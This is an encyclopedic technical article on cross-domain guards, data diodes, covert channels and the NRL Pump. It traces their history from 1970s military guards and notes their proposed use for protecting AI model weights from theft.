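# Cross-domain guards and data diodes for isolating high-sensitivity networks

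## What guards and one-way links protect

Governments and armed forces keep their most sensitive data on networks separated from the internet. Power companies and railways do something similar with the computers that run their safety equipment. Some data still has to move into and out of these networks. A cross-domain solution (CDS) is an approved system that controls what passes between two networks. It may contain a data diode, a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, and a guard, a system that checks each item against a release policy and then passes, changes or blocks it. Defence agencies have used both since the late twentieth century to connect classified networks to less trusted ones. Between 2024 and 2026, AI security researchers proposed using the same equipment to protect the weights of the most capable AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

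### Security domains and the air gap

A security domain is a network or group of systems that one organisation runs under one security policy. The usual example is a Secret network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), also counts a test network with looser rules than the live one, and the internet, which has no defined policy. A domain can sit inside another domain, as when a Secret network has a section that only Australian citizens may use. Such a section is called an enclave, and its security depends partly on the network around it.

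Most domains are ranked by military classification, which runs from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. According to the chapter *Multilevel security* in Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), the original idea was that the loss of a Secret document could lead to deaths, and the loss of a Top Secret one to many deaths. Most government systems now hold data at a single level. The United States runs one network for Secret material, another for Top Secret material, and separate unclassified networks.

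When two domains connect, the more sensitive one is the high side and the less sensitive one is the low side. The terms are relative, so a Secret network is the high side when it connects to the internet and the low side when it connects to a Top Secret network. If both domains have the same classification, the owner of the connecting system should treat its own domain as high and every other as low, according to the Australian guidance.

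An air gap, in the strict sense, is the absence of any network connection, so data moves only on media that someone carries. The arrangement is simple to understand but tiresome to work with. Anderson retells the account of Paul Karger, who had to log off a Confidential system, walk across a yard to a different hut, show a pass to an armed guard and log on to a Secret system more than a dozen times a day while working for the US Air Force in the 1960s. Data still crosses an air gap, because administrators have to bring in software updates and users carry files over when they need them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats each USB stick as a temporary connection, often one without the filtering and logging that a cross-domain solution would apply.

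### The two Bell–LaPadula rules

The standard account of what a high side needs comes from two researchers at the MITRE Corporation. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to give "security" and "compromise" precise mathematical meanings. The model that grew out of their work has two rules. Let *s* be a running program and *o* a file or other container of data, each with a level:

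- **No reading up.** *s* may read *o* only if level(*s*) ≥ level(*o*).
- **No writing down.** *s* may write to *o* only if level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*).

The first rule applies the system used for paper documents to computers, so a person with a Confidential clearance may not open a Secret file. The second rule is less obvious because it stops a program running at Secret from writing to an unclassified file, even when the user has the right to use both. Sandhu (1993) gives an example in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*. Dick, a loyal user with a Secret clearance, uses a text editor written by Harry, who has no clearance. The editor also copies every file Dick opens and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Under the second rule, the editor cannot create an unclassified copy while it runs at Secret. It can only create a Secret copy, which the first rule stops Harry from reading. The second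 rule restricts programs rather than people, so Dick may still write an unclassified letter, since his employer trusts him to leave secrets out of it, but he must log in at the unclassified level to do so.

Reading moves information from the file to the program, and writing moves it from the program to the file. Both rules therefore forbid information from flowing from a higher level to a lower one. With two levels, H and L, the only forbidden flow is from H to L.

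A diode that points from low to high enforces this policy between two networks. If the diode is the only link, a program on the high side cannot write to a low machine, because there is no path for the bits to travel. A low program cannot read a high file either, since the contents would have to come back across the link. An operating system enforces the rules in software, where one flaw can undo them, but no change of settings or code can reverse a diode. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes the hardware in a *unidirectional gateway* as "physically unable to send any information at all back" to the source.

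Most network programs rely on replies, but over a one-way link the sender on the low side never gets one, not even a confirmation that a file arrived. Products therefore include software on both sides of the link that copies databases across and imitates the server each program would normally connect to.

### Inward and outward diodes

An inward diode keeps secrets in by allowing data to flow only into the protected network. An intelligence agency might use one to load bulk operational data from a less sensitive network into a classified one. Analysts on the classified network receive everything sent through the diode, but none of their work can leave by the same route.

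An outward diode lets data leave the protected network but not enter it, which keeps attackers out. It is used where interference is a greater danger than disclosure. In Anderson's example, an electricity company's dispatching staff need to see the state of the safety systems but must never be able to alter it. A diode from the safety network to the dispatching network would deliver the readings and leave no path for commands to return. The same reasoning applies to a railway whose passenger displays take their information from the signalling system.

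The theory behind the outward case reverses the Bell–LaPadula rules. Ken Biba observed in 1975 that the reversed rules protect integrity, because integrity limits who may alter a message, whereas secrecy limits who may read it. If levels stand for trustworthiness, *s* may read *o* only if level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*), and may write to it only if level(*s*) ≥ level(*o*). Reliable data may flow down to less reliable systems, but unreliable data may not flow up.

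A diode can stop either leaks or attacks from passing through it, depending on its direction, but not both. An inward diode carries malicious files as readily as useful ones. Anderson notes that nothing in Bell–LaPadula prevents malware from copying itself upward, and Sandhu points out that the rules even allow an unclassified program to overwrite and destroy a Secret file. Malware that arrives through an inward diode can wreck the high side, but to steal anything it needs another way out, such as a carried disk or a separate export link. The Australian guidance lists that combination among the main threats. An outward diode stops an outsider's commands but lets a disloyal employee, or malware that came in on a technician's laptop, send out everything the network holds.

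Better engineering cannot remove the difficulty, because it follows from the rules themselves. If the secrecy and integrity rules share one scale of levels, a program may read a file only if the program's level is both at least as high and at most as high as the file's, so the two levels must be equal. The same holds for writing, and Sandhu concludes that no information flows between levels. Separate scales for secrecy and integrity help in many cases, but not between a network that is high on both and one that is low on both. Strictly applied, the rules require an air gap between those two networks.

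Any working connection to the high-sensitivity network must then be an exception, and a guard polices that exception. In Sandhu's description, information may flow from the high network (H) to a sanitising process, and from that process to the low network (L), but never directly from H to L. He adds that designers usually treat such cases as falling outside the formal model. Anderson makes the same complaint more bluntly, saying that keeping users and programs apart is the easy part and that the model doesn't cover how to protect the one program allowed to break the rules. The safety of the exception therefore depends on the quality of the guard.

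### Diodes, guards, firewalls and complete systems

People often use "data diode" and "unidirectional gateway" loosely. NIST's *Data Diode* entry lists "unidirectional gateway" as a synonym, while its separate entry for the gateway covers both the hardware and the software around it. A diode alone controls only the direction of data flow, so it cannot distinguish a weather report from a virus.

A firewall controls which connections networks may make to each other, mainly by address and type of traffic. An administrator can set it to allow connections in only one direction, but replies still come back through it, and an attacker who takes control of it can change the setting. It also usually passes the original traffic through intact. For these reasons, the Australian Cyber Security Centre restricts ordinary gateways to lower-risk connections.

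A guard ends the connection from one network, extracts the message or file, checks it, and sends what it approves over a new connection to the other network. It may compare the content with a fixed format, search for classification markings, or convert a document into a simpler form that leaves out hidden code. Much writing on the subject uses "guard" and "cross-domain solution" interchangeably, but a guard may lack some of the protections that a complete system needs.

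The complete system is called a cross domain solution (CDS). The official US definition, in NIST's *cross domain solution* entry, is a controlled interface for accessing and transferring information between security domains. A CDS may consist of one device or several. The US National Security Agency (NSA) oversees these systems across the US government through its National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office. A typical two-way CDS has a pair of diodes, one for each direction, with servers around them that filter the traffic. Unlike a one-way link, the pair lets data go both ways, so the diodes can't guarantee secrecy or integrity by themselves. They force the traffic in each direction through its own filters, so the upward filters can focus on malware and the downward filters on leaks.

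Even a good CDS protects only the boundary where it is installed. Suppose one system joins a Top Secret network to a Secret one, and another joins that Secret network to an unclassified one. Each link may be acceptable alone, but together they make a path from Top Secret to unclassified that nobody approved. Anderson calls this the cascade problem. It is one reason officials assess each installation in its own setting rather than just approving the product.

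### Transfer systems and access systems

A transfer system moves files or messages from one domain to another. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for US classified systems, defines an access system as one that lets a person work in several domains from one device. An analyst might have a Secret desktop in one window and an unclassified desktop in another. Only keystrokes, mouse movements and screen images cross the boundary, and the files stay in their own domains. The user needs a clearance for the highest domain on the screen.

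Access systems have their own risks, the simplest being that someone types a secret into the wrong window. In a "browse-down" system, a user at a high workstation views a low desktop, and the low side receives little beyond clicks and keystrokes. Anderson describes a version that lets users follow links but not enter text, and he thinks it can at best keep honest people from careless mistakes. In a "browse-up" system, a user at a low workstation views a high desktop. The Australian Cyber Security Centre rules this out for classified work on an untrusted device, because malware on that device could record the classified screen and send commands into the high side.

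### Covert channels

A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. The term comes from Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, whose example was a program's effect on the load of a shared computer. In a variant that Sandhu uses, a Secret program and an unclassified program run on the same machine. The Secret program either claims most of the free memory or leaves it alone. The unclassified program then requests a large block and records a 1 if the request fails or a 0 if it succeeds. Repeating this leaks a secret one bit at a time, even though neither program reads or writes a forbidden file.

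Using separate computers removes shared memory as a hidden path for data, but other hidden paths can remain. If the high side confirms each delivery from the low side, the timing of those confirmations can carry a message. Data can also be hidden inside a legitimate file, although the file itself is a permitted channel. According to the Australian guidance, a cross-domain solution (CDS) that handles complex file types can reduce this leakage but is unlikely to end it.

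Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate, which is easier than closing every channel. According to Anderson, the US Department of Defense set a target of one bit per second, about the lowest rate that developers have consistently achieved in ordinary operating systems. Whether that is low enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a ten-megabyte satellite photograph takes about two and a half years to leak, while a 256-bit cryptographic key takes little more than four minutes.

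### Why model weights are an unusual secret

The weights of an AI model resemble a classified file in that one stolen copy is enough. Whoever has it can run the model on other machines, and the developer cannot recall it. But the weights are much larger. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, while a page-long answer from the model takes only a few thousand bytes. An operator could therefore limit how fast data leaves the network so that answers get out but stealing all the weights is slow. This protection weakens as the number of users grows, because the limit must be higher to let all their answers through.

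Such a limit can catch leaks that inspecting items one at a time can miss. Anderson notes that an agency might willingly release any one satellite photograph but not the whole collection, which would reveal what its satellites can do. A thief could likewise send weights out in fragments, each too small to look suspicious. To catch that, the system has to track the total that leaves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks that a CDS monitor the volume of traffic and act when it passes a set threshold.

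## The first guards, 1970s to 1990s

The US military began building guards in the late 1970s. It did not trust any one computer to keep Secret and Top Secret data apart, so it ran separate computers for different classifications and needed a controlled way to pass messages between them.

### Separate computers for each classification

The distrust came from tests in which "tiger teams" tried to break into commercial operating systems. The tests began in the late 1960s, and the teams succeeded every time, according to *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, which Walker wrote in 1980 as a Department of Defense official. A user with a Secret clearance might therefore find a way to read Top Secret files on a shared machine. The usual answer was to run the computer "system high", requiring every user to have a clearance for the most sensitive data on it.

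Another approach was periods processing, in which operators ran the computer at one classification for some hours, stopped it, cleared it and restarted it at another. Security officers worried about what might remain in memory or on the disk, and some sites bought extra computers just for highly classified work, according to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*.

Gerald Dinneen, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, described the problem of sharing information among offices with different clearances in his keynote address, printed in the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative Program* (1979). He imagined a message system in which 25 sources supply 200 offices, but five sources refuse to share their information because ten of the offices lack the right clearance. The department could clear every office to a higher level than it needs, run duplicate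 systems, or deny some people information they need for their jobs. Dinneen preferred to build a computer that could be trusted to keep the levels apart.

Engineers tried to do this with a security kernel, a small part of the operating system that checks every attempt a program makes to access data. The most serious attempt was the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS), which imitated Unix on top of a kernel. In *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, a survey of such projects for the Naval Research Laboratory, Landwehr (1981) reported that the KSOS developers had aimed for about half the speed of ordinary Unix and had fallen far short. Their contract ended in December 1980.

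A guard was a smaller project because the computers on either side could keep their ordinary software and each run at a single security level. Only the machine between them had to be trustworthy. The first guards were meant to run on KSOS, but KSOS was late, so the early versions ran on ordinary Unix.

### The ACCAT Guard

The ACCAT Guard connected a high computer and a low computer over the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. The US Navy and the Defense Department's research agency paid for it, and Logicon built it. Encryption units on the lines used a different key for each computer, so the two could share the network without reading each other's traffic. The two streams met only at the guard, which had a unit for each key.

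John Woodward of the MITRE Corporation presented the guard's rules at the 1979 seminar. Users could send mail to the other side or query its database. Mail and queries going up needed no approval because, according to Woodward's slides, upward traffic posed no security issue. A person had to review anything coming down. Staff sanitised database replies by removing the sensitive parts, and a Security Watch Officer then decided how to classify the rest. If the low computer could hold data at that level, the guard released the reply. Otherwise, the reply went back for more sanitising. The officer also reviewed queries that high users sent down, since a query can reveal what the user is working on.

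Lowering the classification of information in this way is called downgrading. Sometimes the information must first be sanitised, for example by deleting the name of a source from a report. In other cases the information was never sensitive. A Secret network treats everything on it as Secret, even a lunch invitation, because ordinary computers cannot label their data reliably. A person or a machine still has to confirm that the invitation contains nothing sensitive before it leaves the network.

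### The Forces Command guard

Tests of the ACCAT Guard led its developers to look for ways to reduce the watch officer's workload. Logicon's next guard, for US Army Forces Command, released some replies automatically. The command wanted people at less secure sites to use its Top Secret computer without paying to upgrade those sites to Top Secret.

Logicon's *FORSCOM Security Monitor (FSM) Computer Program Development Specification* (1981) describes the design. A remote user logged on to the guard, which then logged on to the Top Secret computer on the user's behalf. The guard tracked the whole session to determine which replies to expect at each point. If the computer sent a fixed prompt that the guard could match exactly, the guard could pass it to the user at once. Everything else, such as the text of a teleconference message, went to a person called the Screener, who read it one screen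 at a time and accepted or rejected it. The Screener had to confirm an acceptance before the guard released the text.

The guard also checked traffic going up, which the ACCAT Guard had let through. It forwarded only the commands that remote users were allowed to run and returned an error message for the rest. Logicon thought this was necessary because automatic release gave the remote user more freedom. One program in the guard had the privilege of writing from high to low, in violation of the second Bell–LaPadula rule, so the security of the whole system depended on it. It also logged its decisions.

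The Army tested the guard where everyone had a Top Secret clearance, so that a mistake would not cause a real leak. Landwehr reported that it performed well enough for the test but that some users complained. One operator screened the traffic for all the terminals. MITRE was already designing two similar guards, for NASA's space shuttle planning and for Korean air intelligence, that would need no operator. These guards would rely on knowing what the user was doing, because an editing command produces a predictable reply, whereas a database query could return something sensitive.

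The Military Message Experiment, a trial of electronic mail for military users, also provided evidence that people approve requests carelessly. Its software asked users to confirm any action that could leak information to a lower level. According to Landwehr, most confirmed every request without understanding it or thinking about the consequences. These were ordinary users approving their own actions, so the result may be too pessimistic for a watch officer whose job is to review other people's messages. But a Screener who reads routine output all day could easily fall into the same habit.

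### The Standard Mail Guard

By the 1990s, officers on classified networks wanted to exchange email with people outside them. Richard Smith's *Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (1994) describes a product that his employer, Secure Computing Corporation, built to connect a Secret network to an unclassified one. It became known as the Standard Mail Guard. According to the product listing *mls tools*, it carried email in both directions and blocked all other network services.

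No watch officer read the messages. The guard applied a set of filters, and each site chose which ones to switch on:

- The address filter checked that the sender and every recipient were on an approved list.
- The label filter looked for a line in which the author stated the message's classification.
- The attachment filter allowed only certain file types, which could keep out programs carrying viruses.
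- The review filter looked for a tag showing that special software on the sender's computer had reviewed each attachment.
- The signature filter checked a digital signature, and could also check that the signer had permission to send mail through the guard.

A further filter could require encryption. The filters were supposed to show that an authorised person had knowingly decided to release the message. This moved the decision from an officer in the middle to the author, which was quicker. But nobody independent read the text, and the guard had to rely on what the author's ordinary computer sent it. Malware on that computer could add an "Unclassified" line to a Secret document. A signature is harder to forge, though it shows only who signed a message, not whether the contents are harmless.

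The designers concentrated on ensuring that nothing could bypass the filters. They used ordinary mail software at both ends of the guard and put their own filtering programs in the middle. The operating system prevented the mail software from reading messages across the boundary, so every message had to go through the filters. Formal analysis supported the narrow claim that the guard would reclassify a message if and only if it passed whatever filters the site had applied. Richard Smith noted that this held however weak the filters were.

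The checks added little time. In a table he revised after the paper's publication, delivery took an average of 35 seconds with no filters and 44 seconds with signature checks.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a ship reports its position every hour on a Secret naval network, and a port authority on an unclassified network needs to know roughly where the ship is. A guard between the two networks might handle each report as follows.

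1. **Receive the message.** The guard accepts it on the high-side connection from an approved sender.
2. **End the network protocol.** The connection stops at the guard, which keeps the message and discards the addressing and control data around it.
3. **Parse the format.** The guard splits the message into fields. If a field is missing, repeated or too long, it rejects the message.
4. **Check the fields and labels.** It compares each value with a rule, and rounds or deletes values that are too precise or too sensitive.
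5. **Search for forbidden words.** Guards often have a "dirty word" list of code names and classification markings.
6. **Refer doubtful items to a reviewer.** A person decides about anything the rules do not cover.
7. **Log the decision.** The log records the original message, the version for release and the name of any reviewer.
8. **Release the message.** The guard writes a new message from the approved values and sends it over a separate connection on the low side.

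The table shows what happens to one invented report.

| Field | Secret version | Rule | Unclassified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message type | Position report | Must be an approved type | Position report |
| Label | Secret, for sanitising | Must be present; replace after all other checks | Unclassified |
| Ship | 214 | Must be one of 40 approved ships | 214 |
| Time | 14:02 | Replace with the hour on the guard's own clock | 14:00 |
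| Latitude | 36°47′ N | Round to a whole degree | 37° N |
| Longitude | 14°22′ E | Round to a whole degree | 14° E |
| Sensor | Name of the receiver | Delete | None |
| Remarks | Empty | Refer to a reviewer if not empty | None |

The released position is about 22 nautical miles from the true one. If the remarks field had contained "engine trouble, speed reduced", the reviewer could have deleted that remark and released the rest.

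Rounding each report does not fully protect a series of them. If the latitude changes from 37 to 38 degrees between two reports, a reader can tell that the ship crossed 37°30′ during that hour. Whoever writes the rules has to consider what the reports reveal together, because the guard in this example checks them one at a time.

### Free text, documents and images

The rules for the position report work because they describe everything that may pass. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this approach of blocking all data by default and allowing only what is known to be good. It lists fixed-format messages between military systems as one use for cross-domain solutions.

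A guard can't check free text against a list of every harmless English sentence, so it has to look for signs of harm instead. A list of forbidden words catches a code name that an officer has overlooked in a paragraph. It misses a code name with one letter changed, and it misses "the big ship leaves on Tuesday", which may be secret even though it contains no forbidden word. In *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions*, Scott Smith (2015) wrote that it takes little imagination to defeat these lists. He recommended human review for small volumes of unstructured traffic and automatic review for large volumes of structured traffic.

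Documents are harder still, because a file may contain comments, earlier drafts or small programs that do not appear on the printed page. Images can also hide data. A picture with a million pixels stores three colour values for each pixel, and changing the last binary digit of every value makes no difference that a person would notice. A thief could use those three million bits to carry more than 11,000 256-bit encryption keys. Scott Smith noted that guards often convert media files to a common uncompressed format before inspecting them. Conversion removes hidden programs, but a message hidden in the colour values may survive. Later requirements included stricter rewriting of files and checks in hardware.

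### Why inspection cannot exclude hidden data

Lampson described the underlying difficulty in 1973, before the first of these guards. He called it the confinement problem: how to run a program on private data without letting the program pass that data to someone else. Blocking its access to files and other programs is not enough, because some of its output has to leave. Lampson's example was a computing service's bill, since a dishonest program could encode a customer's data in the amounts. The developers of a secure version of an IBM operating system made the same point at the 1979 seminar, listing accounting data and error records among the "innocent" communications that could conceal a leak.

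The same thing can happen with a guard. Suppose malware on the high side can choose between two messages that the guard would approve. If an accomplice on the low side knows the code, the choice conveys one bit. In general, if the guard would release any of *N* versions of an item, the choice of version can carry up to log₂ *N* bits. To reduce this to zero, the guard would have to release the same item every time, which would make the connection useless.

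For the position report, *N* is small enough to calculate. With 40 ships, 181 whole degrees of latitude and 360 of longitude, there are about 2.6 million possible reports, so each can carry about 21 bits. Malware that could falsify every value would need 13 reports to send a 256-bit key, and it would probably attract attention by placing ships in deserts. If the guard had passed the minutes of the time field unchanged, each report could have carried nearly six more bits. A remarks field of 200 letters, digits and spaces could carry more than 1,000 bits, enough to send the whole key in one message.

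The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects a guard for complex files only to slow leaks of data hidden inside valid data, because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide it. It also warns that forbidden-word lists alone will not stop someone who leaks deliberately.

### Accidents and deliberate leaks

The argument about hidden data applies only if an attacker already controls something on the high side and has an accomplice on the low side. Many of the leaks that the early guards were built to prevent were mistakes, such as attaching the wrong file, replying to the wrong person or forgetting that one paragraph came from a Secret report. Address lists, labels and a human reviewer can all catch these, because nobody is trying to disguise them.

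These measures also make deliberate theft harder. The attacker has to learn the guard's rules, invent a code that fits them and wait while the data leaves in small pieces. Each piece adds a log entry that investigators can examine later. Rewriting destroys codes that depend on details the guard does not preserve, such as the exact minute in the position report. A reviewer can notice that a harmless-looking sentence gives away a plan, but cannot see a message hidden in the last digits of an image's colour values. A site that wants protection from both dangers therefore needs strict formats as well as human reviewers.

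Landwehr wrote in 1981 that there was no useful measure of a system's security, and that the only realistic candidates were the difficulty of breaking in and the rate at which information could escape. Walker described one organisation that set its own limit on hidden channels in computers. It would tolerate a channel about as fast as a teletype, roughly ten characters a second, because it assumed that physical security could control the slower channels, but not one as fast as a line printer. A channel at teletype speed can carry more than 800,000 characters a day.

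## One-way links and the Pump, 1988 to 2005

Guards need elaborate checks mainly because some traffic travels from high to low. Many sites needed only to bring news, email and database updates into a classified network, which an inward diode allows. Fred Cohen wrote about a "digital diode" in 1988, and Australian defence scientists had built an optical one by 1995, according to *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999). In 1993, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory instead kept a reply path, because senders need to know what has arrived, and tried to limit how much information malware could leak through it.

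### An optical diode made from ordinary parts

Stevens worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, and his diode used only parts that anyone could buy. The main one is the fibre optic transceiver, which turns a computer's electrical signals into light and incoming light back into electrical signals. Stevens chose transceivers with two separate ports, a transmit port containing a light-emitting diode and a receive port containing a light sensor.

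Two fibres normally join a pair of transceivers, one for each direction. Stevens used only one fibre, which runs from the low side's transmit port to the high side's receive port. The high transceiver can still emit light, but no fibre carries it to the low side.

The low transceiver will not work unless its receive port detects a carrier signal, which would normally arrive over the missing fibre from the device at the other end. Stevens added a third transceiver just to supply that signal. He thought this was cheaper than modifying the low transceiver, and it let him use only standard products.

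| From | To | What the fibre carries |
|---|---|---|
| Low transceiver, transmit port | High transceiver, receive port | Data |
| Third transceiver, transmit port | Low transceiver, receive port | Carrier signal only |
| High transceiver, transmit port | No connection | Nothing |

Secrecy then requires that no fibre runs from the high transmit port to the low receive port, and that nobody has replaced the high side's light sensor with a component that can also emit light. A person can check both conditions. If they hold, nothing can return through the diode, even when malware controls the computers at both ends. The site has to lock the equipment away, since anyone who can reach it could connect a return fibre.

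Some transceivers send and receive over a single fibre. Stevens warned against using these in a diode. The fibre that carries data up could also carry light down, and there is no separate return fibre to leave out.

### The software on each side

Most network programs use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiver confirms the data it gets and the sender resends anything that goes missing, so TCP cannot work over a one-way link. Stevens's prototype carried email and files over the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which does not require confirmation.

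1. **Wait for the link.** The sending program waits until no other program is using the diode and then takes the next serial number.
2. **Send a header.** A small packet gives the type, length, origin and destination of the data, along with timing information and the serial number.
3. **Send the data.** The program can pause between packets if the receiver is slow.
4. **Mark the end.** Another small packet shows that the transmission is complete. The sender records the details in case it has to repeat the message.
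5. **Receive and log.** A program on the high side collects the data, delivers it and logs what arrived.

If the high side has messages with serial numbers 1041 and 1043 but not 1042, a checking program adds 1042 to a list of messages to resend. Someone must then take the list to the low side, where another program resends the missing messages. Stevens kept this step off the network because sending the list electronically could create a covert channel.

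Passing the list by hand narrows that channel but does not close it. Malware on the high side could falsely report two of the last 1,000 messages as missing. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so its choice can carry almost 19 bits. A person who handles the list would see only two ordinary-looking message numbers.

The high side also can't tell from serial numbers that the latest message was lost until another one arrives. Stevens suggested that the low side regularly send a summary of everything it had transmitted, which the high side could compare with its log. If a summary was lost too, the high side would notice that it hadn't arrived on schedule.

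He expected other services to work in the same way. A program could copy web pages across and resend them whenever they changed. A database may be too large to send repeatedly, so the low side would have to send one full copy and then every later change, which the high side would apply to its own copy. A lost change could leave the two versions different, so database copying depends on solving the reliability problem.

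### What happens without acknowledgements

Packets often go missing because the receiving computer cannot store them fast enough. Stevens recommended a faster machine, larger memory buffers and a high priority for the receiving program. He cited an Australian experiment in which these measures let a link run at 98% of its theoretical 10 megabits per second without losing data.

Even a very low loss rate matters when the file is large. Suppose a file takes one million packets, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being lost. The chance that everything arrives is

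(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The link loses an average of one packet per file, and 63% of files arrive with at least one gap. A two-way protocol would repair a gap by requesting the missing packet again.

The simplest remedy is to send everything twice, which halves the speed of the link. If losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies of a particular packet is one in a trillion, and the chance of a gap anywhere in the file falls to about one in a million.

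An error-correcting code adds extra data that the receiver can use to rebuild lost data. For example, the sender could add one packet after every ten. Each bit of the extra packet is 1 if an odd number of the ten packets have a 1 in that position, and 0 otherwise. If any one of the eleven packets is lost, the receiver can calculate it from the others.

The file now consists of 100,000 groups of eleven packets. A group fails only if it loses at least two packets. Each group contains 55 pairs of packets, so the chance that a given group fails is about 55 in a trillion, and the chance that at least one group in the file fails is about 5.5 in a million.

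| Method | Extra data | Chance of a gap in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Send once | None | 63% |
| Add one packet to every ten | 10% | About 1 in 180,000 |
| Send twice | 100% | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

These figures assume that packets are lost independently, which is often too optimistic. If the receiving computer stalls for half a second, it may miss hundreds of packets in a row, including several from the same group. The sender can reduce this risk by spreading each group over a longer period or by sending the second copy a few minutes later. Neither method helps if the high computer is switched off for a day. The low side will keep sending, and the operators will need stored copies to fill the gap.

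### Proxies that imitate a two-way protocol

Stevens wrote programs for his own link, but a site may not be able to change the software it already uses. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) describes how diode products get data out of the systems that monitor and control electricity networks by using proxies, which are programs that take the place of the other party in a connection.

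A TCP connection opens with three messages, in which the client requests a connection, the server accepts, and the client confirms. The client also needs acknowledgements during the transfer. Chan and Zhou describe a proxy on the sending side that acts as the server, completing the opening exchange and acknowledging the data. Another component takes the data out of the TCP connection, repackages it for the one-way link, and may add encryption and error correction.

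A proxy on the receiving side then acts as the client, opening a separate TCP connection to the real server and delivering the data. The server's replies stop at this proxy. The original client and server can therefore run unmodified, although no TCP connection exists between them.

Because the sending proxy imitates the receiver's acknowledgements, the client receives one before the data has crossed the link. If the client then deletes its copy and a packet is lost, there may be no complete copy at either end. A careful design keeps copies at the sending proxy for some time. The arrangement also fails for any program that needs a real answer, such as one querying a database, because the proxy can acknowledge the query but cannot supply the results.

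### The Sandia and Starlight links

Curt Nilsen, a manager at Sandia National Laboratories, developed another one-way link while working on arms control. He wanted people on both classified and unclassified systems to see unclassified monitoring data remotely. Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes his link, which paired a light-emitting diode with a light detector and used special protocols to make delivery reliable. Nilsen joked that data could return only if the detector "turns itself into a light bulb", which is close to the replacement of parts that Stevens wanted inspectors to look for.

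The early version used a computer's serial port. When a summer student needed more speed, a colleague of Nilsen's suggested 155-megabit-per-second network cards. The card supplier put him in touch with the founder of Owl Computing Technologies, which obtained rights to the design in 1998 and later an exclusive licence. Owl sold the product to government agencies, defence companies and heavy industry.

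The Starlight Interactive Link, which Stevens's organisation developed in the 1990s, let a user at a workstation on the high network also work on the low network. A hardware switch between the keyboard and the computer sends keystrokes either to the high workstation or directly to a server on the low network. The server's screen images come up through a diode and appear in a window on the high workstation. Malware on the workstation cannot send data down because keystrokes for the low network never pass through the workstation.

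### How an acknowledgement leaks

The Naval Research Laboratory's work began with the problem of copying a low database to a high one. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, considered several ways to do this without a reply. A low program could leave each message where a high program could read it, but would not know when it was safe to delete the message. If the high program checked once a second, the low program could safely send only one message a second. Checking constantly would waste computing time. The low program could also write straight into the high system, but as with a diode, the sender could not detect an error.

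Ordinary networks solve the problem with a buffer, a store that holds messages until the receiver takes them. The sender gets an acknowledgement as soon as its message enters the buffer. If the buffer is full, the sender waits until the receiver removes a message.

This wait lets malware on the high side signal to a cooperating program on the low side. The malware stops taking messages until the buffer fills up. Each time the low-side program sends another message, the malware varies how long it waits before making room. A short wait can mean 0 and a long wait can mean 1.

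Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, give an example in which the high side can make each reply take either 1 or 2 milliseconds. To find the maximum rate, count the different sequences of replies that fit into a given time. Let *N*(*k*) be the number that take exactly *k* milliseconds. Every sequence ends with either a 1-millisecond reply or a 2-millisecond reply, so

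*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − 1) + *N*(*k* − 2)

This produces the Fibonacci numbers. Five sequences take 4 milliseconds, for example, and eight take 5 milliseconds. For long sequences, each extra millisecond multiplies the number by about 1.618, so the channel can carry

log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per millisecond

Malware that used the two replies equally often would send one bit every 1.5 milliseconds on average. The best code uses the short reply about 62% of the time and is slightly faster. It would leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than 0.4 seconds.

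If the malware can also wait 3 milliseconds, 4 milliseconds and so on, the limit rises towards one bit per millisecond. In general, a channel with a minimum reply time of *O* can carry at most 1/*O* bits per unit of time. Kang and Moskowitz used this limit as their worst case for a link without protection.

Replying at fixed intervals would remove the signal, but the interval would have to be long enough for the high side's slowest possible response, so every transfer would run at that speed.

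### How the Pump works

The Pump is a device that sits between the two networks and has its own buffer. A message passes through it like this:

1. The low system sends a message to the Pump.
2. The Pump stores the message in its buffer.
3. The Pump waits for a random time and then acknowledges the message.
4. The Pump separately sends the message to the high system.
5. The high system acknowledges it, and the Pump removes it from the buffer.

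If the low system receives no acknowledgement, it sends the message again. The Pump can recognise a repeat by its message number. The acknowledgement lets the low system confirm that the Pump has its data, which a diode's sender cannot do.

The random delay has to be long enough to hide what the high side is doing but not so long that it slows normal work. Kang and Moskowitz set its average from the high side's recent behaviour. The Pump records how long the high side took to acknowledge the last *m* messages and calculates the average, *H*. It then tries to make the average reply to the low side take the same time:

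*A* = *H* − *O* − *αs*

Here *A* is the average random delay and *O* is the fixed time needed to send a reply. In the last term, *α* is the chance that the buffer is full and *s* is the average extra wait when it is. Suppose the high side takes 12 milliseconds on average, the fixed time is 1 millisecond, and the buffer is full 10% of the time, with an average extra wait of 10 milliseconds. The Pump's random delays should then average 12 − 1 − (0.1 × 10) = 10 milliseconds.

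Matching the two averages avoids two problems. If the low side receives acknowledgements more slowly than the high side takes messages, both sides waste time waiting. If the low side receives them faster, messages build up until the buffer is full, and the high side again controls the replies.

The Pump draws each delay from an exponential distribution, so longer delays are less likely. The chance that a delay exceeds *t* is *e*^(−*t*/*A*), where *A* is the mean delay. Kang and Moskowitz rejected a distribution with a fixed maximum because malware could send an unmistakable signal by waiting longer than that maximum.

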